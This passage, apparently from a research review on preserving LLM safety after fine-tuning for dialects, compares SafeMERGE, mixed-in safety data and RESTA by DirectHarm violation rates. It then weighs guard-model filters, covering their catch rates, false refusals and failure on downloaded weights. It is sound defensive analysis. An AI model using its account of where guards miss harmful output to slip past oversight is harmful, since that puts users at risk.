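Here |V| is the overall size of the matrix V. Suppose, in a layer with two dimensions, that V changes only the first. An update of (4, 3) lies mostly along that dimension and has a ρ of 0.8. An update of (3, 4) has a ρ of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.7, the method keeps the first update as it is and mixes the second with the safety module's update for that layer:

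ΔW(merged) = α ΔW(tuned) + (1 − α) ΔW(safe)

The best thresholds lay between about 0.6 and 0.8. The table compares violation rates on DirectHarm for SafeMERGE, mixed-in safety examples, and RESTA, the safety vector of Bhardwaj and colleagues.

| Model and task | Before | After training | Safety examples mixed in | RESTA | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, mathematics | 5.0 | 27.8 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
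| Llama 2 7B, medical | 5.0 | 12.5 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 8.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics | 11.3 | 28.3 | 12.5 | 11.9 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical | 11.3 | 23.5 | 11.8 | 10.3 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, mathematics | 14.2 | 22.1 | 12.5 | 18.3 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, medical | 14.2 | 20.2 | 13.1 | 15.7 | 11.1 |

SafeMERGE had or tied for the lowest rate in five of the six rows. In the sixth, RESTA was safer but lost almost all of the new skill, with a medical score of 57.1 compared with 72.2 for SafeMERGE. Mixing in safety examples is much easier and came close to SafeMERGE's rate in most rows.

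The comparison probably makes SafeMERGE look somewhat better than it is. The team trained its safety module on 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 examples and kept the least harmful version. It also used DirectHarm scores to choose the threshold for at least one model, then reported results on the same test. A dialect team would need to choose these settings on one set of harmful prompts and test on another.

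With Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, SafeMERGE produced a lower violation rate than the original chat model. It therefore adds refusals as well as restoring them, because the safety module contains new safety training. This could also cause more false refusals, which the main results don't report. SafeMERGE may be more useful for dialects than plain averaging, because a team could train the safety module on refusals and harmless answers in the dialect. In principle, this could supply refusals that never transferred to the dialect.

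Nobody has yet published such a test. SafeMERGE's threshold also treats an update that points away from V as unsafe. This seems to work well enough for mathematics, but the developer's chat training was mostly in English, and learning to write Darija may require changes that point in quite different directions without harming refusals. SafeMERGE might then overwrite much of the dialect training.

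### Filtering the answers with a guard model

A guard model checks the user's prompt, the answer or both, and blocks whatever it labels unsafe. This appeals to small teams because it works with any chat model and doesn't require further training of that model.

The benefit depends on how many harmful answers the guard catches. If a model gives harmful answers to 20% of harmful prompts, and the guard catches a share c of them, the rate that reaches users is

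20% × (1 − c)

With the catch rates from SalamahBench, Qwen3Guard would reduce the 20% to 2.2%, but PolyGuard only to 18.7%. Those catch rates come almost entirely from replies in MSA, so they may not hold for a model that answers in Darija.

Guards for local varieties exist, including LionGuard, which classified the Singlish replies. But the results of Lim and colleagues suggest that using it as a filter would require care. After SFT and KTO, at least 95% of the replies it labelled toxic were refusals, according to the refusal detector. Blocking a refusal does little harm, since the user gets no answer either way. But a guard that reacts to offensive words could also block a moderator who asks what a slur means, or a victim who quotes one.

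A prompt filter needs labelled dialect text, and even then some dialects are harder to classify than others. Zaghouani and colleagues' prompt classifier, for example, did clearly worse in Moroccan than in Egyptian Arabic. Every harmless prompt that a filter flags adds a false refusal to those the chat model already makes.

A guard can only block answers, so it can't make an over-cautious model answer a farmer's harmless question or turn broken Hausa into useful advice. It won't detect a model that steers Bavarian speakers towards worse jobs, because each recommendation looks harmless by itself. It also protects only people who use the model through a service that includes the guard. Many dialect teams publish their model's weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without it.
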